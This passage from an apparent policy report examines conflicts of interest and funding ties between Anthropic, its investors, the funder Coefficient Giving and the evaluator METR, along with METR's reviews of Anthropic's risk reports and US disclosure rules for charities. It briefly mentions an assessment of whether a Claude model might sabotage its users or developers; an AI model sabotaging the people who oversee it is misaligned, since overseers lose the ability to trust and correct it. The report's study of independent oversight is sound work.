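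The number of redactions is also a poor measure of a company's control. In October 2026 METR reviewed another part of the same Anthropic report under stricter terms, which let Anthropic redact anything or veto publication altogether (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions. The three METR reviewers had relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, while the November team had seen far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. An evaluator with more access may have to publish a smaller share of what it knows, even under better terms.

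A redaction removes material the evaluator has already seen, but a company can also stop a check before the evaluator reaches a conclusion. Anthropic did this midway through the November assessment, Bot Mutiny reported, when it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR disclosed the change, but it had no finding to publish and could not force Anthropic to continue.

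METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. There is no sign so far that Anthropic has retaliated. The company opened its records in August, three months after METR (2026) publicly faulted the evidence in an earlier Anthropic report. But even without retaliation, an evaluator may hold back objections to some redactions because it doesn't know how a company will react.

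### An evaluator with a job offer

One member of the November team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job and declined the company's offer. METR disclosed this in its account of how it did the assessment and said a colleague without the conflict had reviewed the person's work.

A job offer from Anthropic just before its listing could have been worth a great deal, especially if it included shares. The evaluator gave up that financial interest by turning the offer down. But anyone still considering a job offer has a reason not to annoy the company that made it. METR handled this through review rather than recusal, perhaps because losing one person would have badly weakened a small team.

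A colleague reviewing the work can repeat a calculation or check whether a sentence is too lenient toward the company, but will find it much harder to notice a question that somebody decided not to ask in an interview. METR's disclosure lets readers take this limitation into account. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, also covers employment ties.

While the assessment was still under way, Anthropic started giving a METR team access close to an employee's, according to its October 15 announcement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

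Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Embedded evaluators who use the company's desks and computers depend on it in some practical ways. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would keep its donors and still pay its staff, but it would lose most of what made the work possible.

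### Karnofsky and other moves

Holden Karnofsky is the best-known personal link between Anthropic and AI safety's main funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He used to run the funder, now works at Anthropic, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges also points out that METR thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work, and that Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, which METR was part of before becoming independent.

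Amodei is one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, whose stakes in the company averaged about $21 billion per founder in late November 2026. Even if she gives away 80% of an average stake, about $4 billion will remain. Conflict rules commonly treat a spouse's financial interests much like one's own, so Karnofsky has a far larger interest in Anthropic than an ordinary employee does.

But he no longer runs the funder. Today the tie would mostly influence other people, such as former colleagues at Coefficient Giving who might hesitate to fund an attack on his employer, or evaluators who remember his support. At Anthropic he led the revision of the policy that recommends outside review, so he has helped set the terms for a kind of work his old organisation helped fund. This is a conflict of interest by the National Academies committee's definition. There is no public evidence that he has used his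 ties to protect Anthropic from a watchdog.

Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving also funds METR indirectly. METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges thinks the parties probably understood from the start where the money would go, but admits having no proof.

Other people have moved between these groups in several directions, and each direction creates a somewhat different worry.

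| Move | Example | How it could affect scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| From funder to company | Karnofsky joined Anthropic | Former colleagues may not want to fund his employer's critics |
| From funder to evaluator | Several prominent METR employees came from Coefficient Giving, according to Gyges | The funder may favour people it knows |
| From company to evaluator | An Anthropic employee joined METR in 2026 | The evaluator may be gentle with old colleagues, or still own shares |
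| From evaluator to company | Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's November team | Evaluators may want to stay employable |

Marriage can create similar ties without anyone changing jobs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended, but that does not show when he and the foundation began discussing the position.

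METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of them. Gyges praised METR's candour but thought METR had understated the problem. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would usually have a conflict of interest, and that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

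The comparison with accountants is useful, but there are many thousands of them, so a firm can usually find one who doesn't know the client. Very few people understand how companies train the most capable models, and most of them have worked at one of those companies or know people who work there. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

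Such experience helps in work like the November assessment, in which METR had to judge, for example, whether Anthropic had really sped up or had just been unusually slow before October 2025. Someone who has trained a large model is more likely to know which records would settle that question and to notice when an important one is missing. A former employee may also know what the company tends to deceive itself about.

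But a shared background can leave everyone on a team with the same blind spots. People who learned the job at Anthropic may accept its idea of a reasonable risk and focus on whether it followed its own rules. Scarce expertise is a good reason to include some former company staff on an evaluation team, but a weaker reason to fill the whole team with them or have them assess their former managers.

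### Do shares bias safety staff?

Employees who leave an AI company for an evaluator may keep their shares in it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, where he was to work on Claude's character, prompted a long online argument about whether such shares distort judgment. One critic asked why he was comfortable accepting equity, and thought people in such jobs should make sure they would not lose huge sums if they found that further training was unsafe.

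Another Anthropic employee replied that equity hardly affected their decisions. They said they never thought about their shares when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money, and that they had found it easy to pledge half of their equity to charity. They thought friends, colleagues and a stable, high-status job distorted people's judgment much more.

Another participant objected that people do not notice everything that influences them. Medical research on small gifts suggests the same. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it, but still believed that equity was a tiny part of their bias.

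The employee had a better argument about donations. Many colleagues plan to support similar causes, so an employee who cares about those causes wants Anthropic's shares to rise even without owning any. Refusing equity would remove the personal gain but leave almost all of this charitable motive. The argument weakens the case that refusing shares fully removes the conflict of interest, but it also means that a safety researcher who owns no shares could still have a reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

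One reply to the point about friends was that it should make people more careful. If social pressure is a large source of bias, staff could refuse equity and also plan how to deal with the pressure. Participants also disagreed about whether holding or refusing equity makes a safety researcher more persuasive. A researcher without shares probably looks more trustworthy to the public, but one with shares can tell colleagues that a costly decision will hurt them all equally.

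Carlsmith agreed that a decision in favour of safety could cost shareholders money, in extreme cases a lot, and that this could bias them or give them different interests from the rest of the world. But he also valued what the money could do for charity and for his own freedom and family. He decided to accept the equity for the time being and said he might give it up later.

He also considered paying safety staff entirely in cash while keeping their total pay the same. That would remove the direct financial interest without making safety work less attractive than other jobs at the company. Expecting safety researchers to refuse their shares would mean a large pay cut for them, and could push some to work on making models more capable instead.

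An evaluator can be stricter with new staff than a company is, since it has no shares of its own to offer them. But the lock-up after Anthropic's listing may prevent someone who leaves Anthropic for an evaluator this winter from selling all of their shares before May 2027. Until then, the evaluator would have to keep that person off assessments of Anthropic or explain to readers why it had not.

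## Whether the money has shaped what watchdogs say about Anthropic

Some critics think the ties between Anthropic, its early investors and the groups that judge it have made watchdogs gentler on Anthropic than on OpenAI. Others think the same donors pay for alarm about AI, and that this alarm leads to rules that suit Anthropic.

A group could exaggerate the dangers of AI in general and still go easy on Anthropic, and Kevin Bass accuses METR of roughly this combination. A critical report on Anthropic can therefore count as evidence against the charge of favouritism and for the charge of exaggeration.

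### The charge that watchdogs go easy on Anthropic

Most of the people who make this charge work in AI safety or follow it closely. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A few donors pay for much of the field, and some of them invested in Anthropic or are close to people who run it.
2. Evaluators and Anthropic's staff often know each other, and some have worked together.
3. A harsh report on Anthropic therefore puts more money and more friendships at risk than a harsh report on OpenAI.
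4. Many safety judgments are close calls, so even honest evaluators will tend to decide them in Anthropic's favour.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, focuses its argument on donors. It says Coefficient Giving has recommended about $336 million in AI safety grants since 2017, or 30 to 40% of all tracked funding. The figure warrants caution because the article later gives the same $336 million as Coefficient Giving's spending on all causes since 2011, which is actually about $7 billion.

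The article's figures from Redwood Research's tax filings are more useful. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Coefficient Giving then gave it a $36.6 million grant in November 2025. A group with finances like these has good reason to care what its main funder thinks. But the new grant is more than twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024, so Redwood may not have to worry about a renewal for years.

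The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had declined the founder's request for $1 million.

The newsletter writer Gyges focuses on METR. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators "such as METR" nearly the same access as an employee. Gyges replied that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that the proposal looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

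These critics have interests too. A rejected applicant may resent the funder, and a newsletter gains readers by exposing a cosy arrangement. Some critics want to stop AI development, and they compete for donations with evaluators who work alongside the companies. Being insiders doesn't make these critics neutral, but their claims still deserve checking.

METR has accepted part of the charge. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and cited gifts from company employees, which METR has since banned, as an example. METR also promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. In a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders", Coefficient Giving acknowledged the concentration of funding. Its chief executive denies that the organization takes Anthropic's side.

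### The charge that the money pays for useful alarm

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of the opposite charge. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), meaning that it was trying to get the rules for its industry written to its own advantage. He also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

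Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, who has since left the White House post, repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026.

Sacks made the charge about Anthropic's own lobbying. In September 2026, after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, three others extended it to nonprofits within about a week. Bass posted his thread on September 14. Crozier (2026) followed three days later with *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, an investigation for the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet. Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, also published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*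 (2026).

Put together, their argument is:

1. Investors in AI companies, Anthropic's in particular, fund groups that test AI models and programmes that pay journalists to cover AI.
2. The evaluators and the journalists produce frightening news about AI.
3. Frightened politicians regulate.
4. The rules help Anthropic, because smaller rivals struggle to comply or because evaluators friendly to Anthropic gain power over everyone.

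Bass summed this up as "selling the problem, and then selling the solution". He added that the groups depend on Anthropic's share price, so they cannot let the company fail. The Foundation for Freedom Online described a similar "reinforcing system" but was more worried about free speech. It fears that people who used to police social media will decide what AI systems may say. Some of its objections to METR are unrelated to money, such as its complaint that METR's chief executive has supported open borders.

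Sacks has the most obvious financial interest. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Investors in startups may gain from lighter regulation. The Foundation for Freedom Online asks for donations to fight censorship, so a new censorship threat helps its fundraising. Bass and the Examiner gain readers, and Bass was also calling for a congressional investigation.

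The Washington Examiner had made a narrower version of the charge in April, in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). It concerned Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who served in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. According to the Examiner, Matheny hired staff with ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor, and those staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported.

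The Georgetown centre opened in 2019 with Open Philanthropy as its main backer, about two years before Anthropic existed. Open Philanthropy therefore cannot have funded the centre's launch to protect Anthropic shares, although that motive could have affected later grants.

### Two raters that put Anthropic first

SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades companies on how they manage risk, has ties to Anthropic through its funding and its advisory board. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI's primary funder is Jaan Tallinn, who has also been an observer on Anthropic's board. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and gives input on technical projects, including the method behind the ratings. SaferAI has no published conflict-of-interest policy, according to the same paper.

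SaferAI scores twelve companies on 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic consistently comes first. But SaferAI has also marked Anthropic down, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. (The article counts three downgrades, though these scores show only two.)

The lower scores are evidence that Tallinn's money has not bought Anthropic a good grade. They are weaker evidence against the charge that watchdogs treat Anthropic better than OpenAI. If OpenAI's score had also fallen by half a point over the same period, from 1.6 to 1.1, Anthropic would have kept the same lead. Testing for favouritism would require comparing how many points each company lost for similar conduct.

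The adviser may matter more than the donor. Someone who helps choose the criteria can favour a company without touching its score, by suggesting that SaferAI measure things the company already does well. Anthropic writes long safety policies, so criteria that reward written policies would help it. The adviser may equally have helped SaferAI ask better questions, and because the criteria are published, other people can debate whether they favour Anthropic.

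The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* also ranked Anthropic first in July 2026, but Anthropic's C+ was only one step above the grades of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outside experts assign the grades, which makes them somewhat more independent of the institute's donors, though the institute still chooses the experts.

Tallinn co-founded the institute, so it too has a link to an Anthropic investor, but its largest known gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Elon Musk gave $10 million to its first research programme in 2015, which did not keep his AI company, xAI, from failing the July 2026 index. Because the gift is old, this is only a weak test of the institute's independence.

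The institute has also campaigned to halt the development of superintelligence. A halt would probably cost Anthropic far more than the company could gain from a C+ grade.

Common Sense Media, which now gets money from Anthropic, also gave Claude its mildest rating among the big chatbots. All three raters that favor Anthropic have some tie to it or to one of its investors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would normally be that Anthropic deserves its place. It would be much more convincing if a rater with no such tie used similar criteria and also put Anthropic first.

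### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews are better evidence than a ranking because METR explains its reasons in them. Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed the part about automated R&D (research that AI does with little human help) in two of them.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR responded in May, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

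Much of the problem was a survey in which Anthropic asked its own staff about using the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error in its own favour that could matter in such a small survey.

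METR objected more generally that Anthropic had concentrated on the full automation of research. AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced the researchers, and that could be dangerous too. METR recommended that Anthropic report a better survey and more forward-looking evidence.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion from the evidence in the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

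Anthropic planned to revise its risk report, so METR wrote an updated review covering the changes it expected. METR still told readers to use the original review, which judged the report as first submitted. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* kept the finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could have spared Anthropic embarrassment by publishing only the updated review.

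In November METR reviewed the same part of Anthropic's August report, this time with access to the private version. METR again accepted that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic reaches that threshold when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which its models improve.

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. Mowshowitz quoted her as writing that, from her reading of METR's separate assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed". Cotra worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy before joining METR. If the first charge is right, someone with her background should be among the least likely to say this in public.

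Within a week Anthropic changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company had told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it filed an amendment saying it had decided that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not say that its July models had met the threshold, and a document from the previous day said that its newest released model probably hadn't. Anthropic therefore moved towards METR's view without conceding its exact point. The timing suggests that METR's criticism may have had some effect, but Anthropic also had lawyers and a stock market listing to consider that week.

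A supporter of the first charge could still find this record suspicious, because in both reviews METR attacked Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its conclusion that catastrophic risk was low. METR (2026) had been more favourable in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. An evaluator that wanted to look tough without doing the company much harm might behave this way, since criticism of a survey is much less damaging than a finding that a model is dangerous.

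The simpler explanation is that METR thought the risk was low. In May it gave reasons that did not depend on Anthropic's report, and nobody has shown that those reasons were wrong. But METR has not yet reviewed an Anthropic model that it considered too dangerous, so nobody knows how plainly it would say so.

Some of METR's other publications are poor evidence of whether it is candid. In September METR (2026) published a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, but Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final version, so a mild sentence could have come from either of them. The May and November reviews are better evidence because METR kept conclusions that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to leave out.

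It is still hard to tell from METR's review of Anthropic alone whether METR is gentler on Anthropic than on OpenAI. To show that it treats them equally, METR would have to review a similar OpenAI report, with similar access, and apply the same standard. If OpenAI had based its case on the same small survey that Anthropic used, and METR had called the case worthless, that would be evidence of favouritism. Any difference in what METR publishes about the two companies may also come partly from what each lets it see.

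### Harsh critics inside the same community

Many of Anthropic's harshest critics share its concern about AI risk and know its staff. In online discussions, some have demanded that Anthropic publicly call on governments to stop the development of human-level AI. Others accused it of weakening its donation match, and someone familiar with the terms replied that early employees had kept theirs. Current and former Anthropic employees take part in these arguments, so the social ties do not stop people from criticizing the company directly to its staff.

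Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the most widely read of these critics, complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report conceded versions of his objections at several points and then ignored those concessions. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the report.

Mowshowitz has served as an evaluator for Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, so he is hardly an outsider, but he writes a newsletter with many subscribers and does not need a grant to publish. A critic in his position can be ruder about Anthropic than a group with thirty salaries to pay might dare to be. His example shows that the community tolerates harsh criticism, but grantees may not feel equally free to offer it.

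The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a better test because it does depend on donations. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which would destroy much of Anthropic's expected value. MIRI says its late 2025 fundraiser included a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn was therefore helping to pay for a campaign against the business of a company he had invested in.

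That is strong evidence against the idea that Tallinn's giving simply protects his shares. But Tallinn is only one donor, and his fund is much smaller than Coefficient Giving. It matters more to the field whether Coefficient Giving turns down groups like MIRI more often than it would if its donors had never invested in Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell from the list of successful applicants.

### Does METR depend on Good Ventures?

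The second charge depends heavily on METR, because Bass begins his argument there. He claims that METR depends financially on Anthropic shares that he says Good Ventures Foundation holds, and that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". METR says it gets free tokens from AI companies but no money, which contradicts the payroll claim.

METR does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its supporters either. Its list includes the Sijbrandij Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Britain's AI Security Institute, and individual donors such as Dylan Field, a co-founder of the design company Figma. The list is good evidence that METR has several sources of money, but it may not include every funder, because METR refers to "many others" and then names only a few of them. METR also gives no amounts, so the list doesn't show how much of its budget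 each funder covers.

Money from Coefficient Giving's donors could also have reached METR indirectly. In the best documented case, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, METR's former parent organization. Good Ventures cannot have paid for this with profits from Anthropic shares, because Moskovitz and Tuna had not yet given the shares away. The sum is also less than a tenth of the roughly $17 million that METR later received through the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

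| Route to METR | What METR or others have disclosed | Connection to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grant from Good Ventures | METR does not name it as a supporter | Would be the tie that Bass describes |
| Alignment Research Center, 2022 | About $1.5 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but gave the shares away only later |
| RAND | $10 million, according to Gyges | Coefficient Giving had funded the RAND programme |
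| Audacious Project | About $17 million | Depends on which donors contributed |
| Longview and Effektiv Spenden | Named, without amounts | Their pooled funds may include money from people with Anthropic shares |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Named, without amounts | Tallinn invested early in Anthropic |
| Individuals from Jane Street | Named as a group, without amounts | The trading firm bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 |

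Bass's post does not mention the Jane Street donors. Their tie to Anthropic is in one respect closer than Good Ventures's, because employees of a trading firm may well earn more when the firm's investments do well, while a foundation cannot pass its gains to its founders. Jane Street has many other investments, so Anthropic's share price probably has little effect on any one donor.

The $10 million from RAND is the most important indirect funding route that anyone has quantified. The Foundation for Freedom Online objects to METR's work with RAND for a different reason, which is that RAND gets more than half of its funding from the US government. That share makes it wrong to treat RAND's money in general as Anthropic's, but the worry about an indirect tie through this programme is reasonable.

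Bass is right that METR has financial links to people who invested in Anthropic. He has not shown that METR depends on Good Ventures, and he is probably wrong that it could not survive Anthropic's failure. Good Ventures owned billions of dollars in other assets before it could have received any Anthropic shares, and several of METR's named supporters have no obvious connection to Anthropic. To show dependence, he would need to know what share of METR's annual budget comes through each route.

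METR also has personal ties to Anthropic. In a profile of Holden Karnofsky on its website in 2024, METR disclosed that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. People who make the first charge worry about this kind of relationship. It fits Bass's account less neatly, because the interest in OpenAI gave Karnofsky a reason to want Anthropic's main rival to do well too.

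### Does the alarm help Anthropic?

Even if Anthropic's investors fund watchdogs that raise alarm about AI, the second charge holds only if that alarm helps Anthropic. The best example is METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which was frightening but welcomed by the company.

On December 4, 2026, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, answered a British parliamentary committee's questions about the assessment. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious. White pointed the committee to Amodei's proposals for legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. White refused to supply the redacted evidence and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

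To someone who believes the second charge, this would look like an example of it. An evaluator with free tokens from Anthropic publishes an alarming finding based on evidence nobody else can check, and Anthropic uses the finding to argue for a law. METR also stands to gain, because Amodei named it as the kind of evaluator that every frontier AI company should let in. If they did, METR would have far more access and influence than it has now, even while still refusing their money.

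But some of METR's people had expected a much less dramatic result. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not anticipated a large acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR now lists among its technical staff, had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. These low forecasts are some evidence that they were not trying to sell alarm.

It is also unclear that the rules would favour Anthropic. Sacks's complaint was about startups, but California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed the month before his post, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties apply to Anthropic and OpenAI but not to most startups. A limit on how fast companies can develop AI would also bind Anthropic, but it would suit whichever company is ahead when it takes effect, and its details could easily favour the company that helped write the law.

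Anthropic does fund advocacy openly, and has given $40 million to Public First Action. It restricted the money to public education and policy work, so the group cannot spend it on elections (Anthropic, 2026). This supports part of Sacks's claim, since the company spends heavily to get AI safeguards into law. It also makes the hidden route through METR's donors look less necessary, because Anthropic can pay people directly to campaign for the laws it wants.

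The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the other main target, pays for journalists to cover AI, often in established newsrooms, and publishes the news outlet Transformer. Bass accused it of placing "AI Doom articles" in The Verge, Science, TIME and other outlets with money from the same donors who fund METR. The Foundation for Freedom Online also complained that philanthropists subsidize journalists who cover the risks of AI.

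Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Tarbell says its donors have no say in what its journalists publish. A newsroom that takes a Tarbell fellow also has its own editors, who can reject or rewrite a bad story.

These protections deal with influence over a particular article, but not with the larger effect of funding on how much coverage a subject gets. More money for reporters on AI harms probably means more articles on AI harms. Even if every article were accurate, readers would see more about AI's dangers than if a different donor had paid for reporters on, say, hospital mergers. This is an ordinary effect of philanthropy, since donors fund journalism about subjects they consider important.

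The funding does not prove that the coverage helps Anthropic. Transformer's article on gifts from Anthropic's employees quoted people hostile to the company and to effective altruism. A publication that existed to sell Anthropic's product would have avoided the subject. A fairer test than picking individual articles would be to compare what Tarbell's fellows write about Anthropic and OpenAI with what their newsroom colleagues write on the same beat.

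The timing of the funding also weakens the second charge. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Coefficient Giving's donors have been paying for AI safety research since at least 2017, about four years before Anthropic existed. They seem to have worried about AI first and invested in Anthropic later, partly because its founders shared their worry. The investment therefore cannot be why they started funding this research, though it could still lead them to favor some kinds of warnings about AI over others.

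### Comparisons that could tell the explanations apart

The published record cannot show what watchdogs decided not to write. If someone at an evaluator dropped an investigation of Anthropic because it would hurt a friend there, outsiders could not tell that from nobody having thought of it. Published criticism comes only from people who went ahead, so the criticism by METR, SaferAI and others rules out complete silence but not some holding back.

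Anthropic's first places are just as hard to interpret. Many safety-minded people chose to work there, so it may well have better safety practices, friendlier graders, or both. A rater could help separate these explanations by removing company names from safety policies and incident reports, then having half its experts grade these versions while the other half grade the originals. If Anthropic's lead over OpenAI were smaller among the experts who couldn't see the names, some of the lead probably came from its reputation or friendships. Experts might recognise Anthropic's prose, so the test would work better with short summaries in a standard format.

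The effect of shared beliefs is harder to separate from that of money. Donors and grantees in AI safety mostly agreed about the risks before any grant, so a grantee that sounds like its donor has not necessarily changed its mind. The study of corporate foundations by Bertrand and colleagues suggests addressing this by checking whether what a grantee says changes when it receives the gift.

In a hypothetical test, readers who do not know who funds whom would score from 0 to 10 how severely each watchdog treats comparable incidents at two companies.

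| Average severity | Anthropic, before the grant | OpenAI, before | Anthropic, after the grant | OpenAI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that got a grant from an Anthropic investor | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Similar groups that did not | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Before the grant, both sets of groups were one point harsher on OpenAI than on Anthropic, which could reflect beliefs they already held or real differences between the companies. Afterwards the gap grew to three points among the funded groups and two points among the others. The increase among the others presumably came from something OpenAI did, since they received no grant. The gap therefore grew by one point more among the funded groups, (3 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 1.

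Even that point might have another cause, such as a new director who arrived at the same time as the money. And because there are few AI watchdogs, a small effect would be easy to miss. But neither a stable belief nor a real change in OpenAI's conduct would produce that point on its own, whereas a simple comparison of funded and unfunded groups could not separate these explanations. The second charge could be tested similarly if the readers scored how alarmingly each group describes AI in general, and how often it supports rules that would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

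Evaluators could help outsiders spot reports that were never written by publishing a list of planned assessments before starting them. Coefficient Giving could also open its files of rejected applications to an outside researcher, who could check whether proposals to investigate Anthropic fail more often than equally good proposals to investigate OpenAI.

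## What funding must be disclosed and what disclosure achieves

An outsider needs to know a grant's donor, amount and date to compare a watchdog's reports before and after it. US law makes some of this information public, depending on the legal form of both the donor and the recipient. The rules are strictest for private foundations and political committees, and much looser for charities and advocacy groups, which include most of the watchdogs.

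### What each US filing shows

A charity's annual return, Form 990, covers its income, spending, directors and highest salaries. The charity also has to name its large donors to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, but it can generally keep those names from the public, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. The main exception is that the public can see any contributors named in the charity's original application for tax exemption.

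Private foundations must disclose more. The IRS does not let them withhold their contributors' names, and their return, Form 990-PF, also lists their grants and investments. That let outsiders check whether Good Ventures Foundation's 2023 shareholdings included Anthropic. The Council on Foundations' *Public Disclosure of Form 990-PF* advises the council's members to include all schedules and attachments when someone requests a copy of the return.

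| Filing | Who files it | What the public can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 990 | Charities, such as METR | Income, spending, top salaries, grants to other organisations | Donors' names |
| Form 990-PF | Private foundations, such as Good Ventures Foundation | Donors, grants and investments | Rejected applicants |
| Form 990 of a donor-advised fund's sponsor | The charity that runs the accounts | How much each grantee received | Which account holder recommended the grant |
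| Form 990 of a 501(c)(4) group | Advocacy groups | Income, spending, grants to other organisations | Donors' names |
| Reports to the Federal Election Commission | Political committees | Larger donors' names, employers and amounts, and spending on each candidate | The people behind a donor that is an organisation |

Advocacy groups have the most donor privacy. Since 2020 they have not had to send the IRS their donors' names, though they must keep the names in their own records, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024).

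Tax returns also appear late. A charity whose financial year follows the calendar must file by mid-May of the next year, and can easily get a six-month extension. A gift received in January 2026 may therefore not appear in a return until November 2027. Good Ventures Foundation's financial year ends in June, so if it received Anthropic shares after June 2025, it doesn't have to file the first return listing them until May 2027.

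### A records search on METR

METR is a good subject for a search because it publishes more about its funding than the law requires. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* collects its tax returns. In May 2026 the newest one on file was for fiscal 2024, according to GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, a page in a commercial charity directory. The returns therefore didn't yet show how much METR had raised in 2025, let alone from whom. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic in 2026. If its financial year follows the calendar, its return for that year may not appear until late 2027.

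The next step is to check donors' tax returns, which can supply the grant amounts that METR's website leaves out. The website names many of METR's supporters, and some of them have to report their grants. The Packard Foundation is a private foundation, so its Form 990-PF should list any grant to METR. The Pew Charitable Trusts files a Form 990, which has a schedule for grants to other organisations. These returns are just as late as METR's own.

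Funding appears sooner in grant databases. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* copies an entry from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, which lists $120,000 for METR from Jaan Tallinn and a matching pledge from him of $428,000. A matching pledge usually pays out only as other people give, so METR may have received less than $548,000. Either way, the database, unlike METR's list, shows the approximate size of METR's tie to Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor.

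The same search can't trace gifts from the other supporters on the list. Individuals, such as the donors from Jane Street, don't file public reports of their gifts to charity, and pooled funds such as Longview's mix many people's money. If some of METR's supporters gave through donor-advised funds, the fund sponsor's tax return would show the total given to METR but not the supporters' names. Most gifts from Anthropic's employees are likely to appear the same way.

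A patient researcher could therefore find the amounts of several of METR's institutional grants, with a delay of up to two years, but could not work out how much of its budget comes from people who own Anthropic stock. Only METR could publish that figure, and even METR may not know who paid into the pooled funds.

### Public First Action

Political committees have to report much faster than charities, usually every month or quarter, and sooner for spending just before an election. But a donor can avoid being named by giving to an advocacy group that passes the money on to the committee. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, is the clearest example in AI policy.

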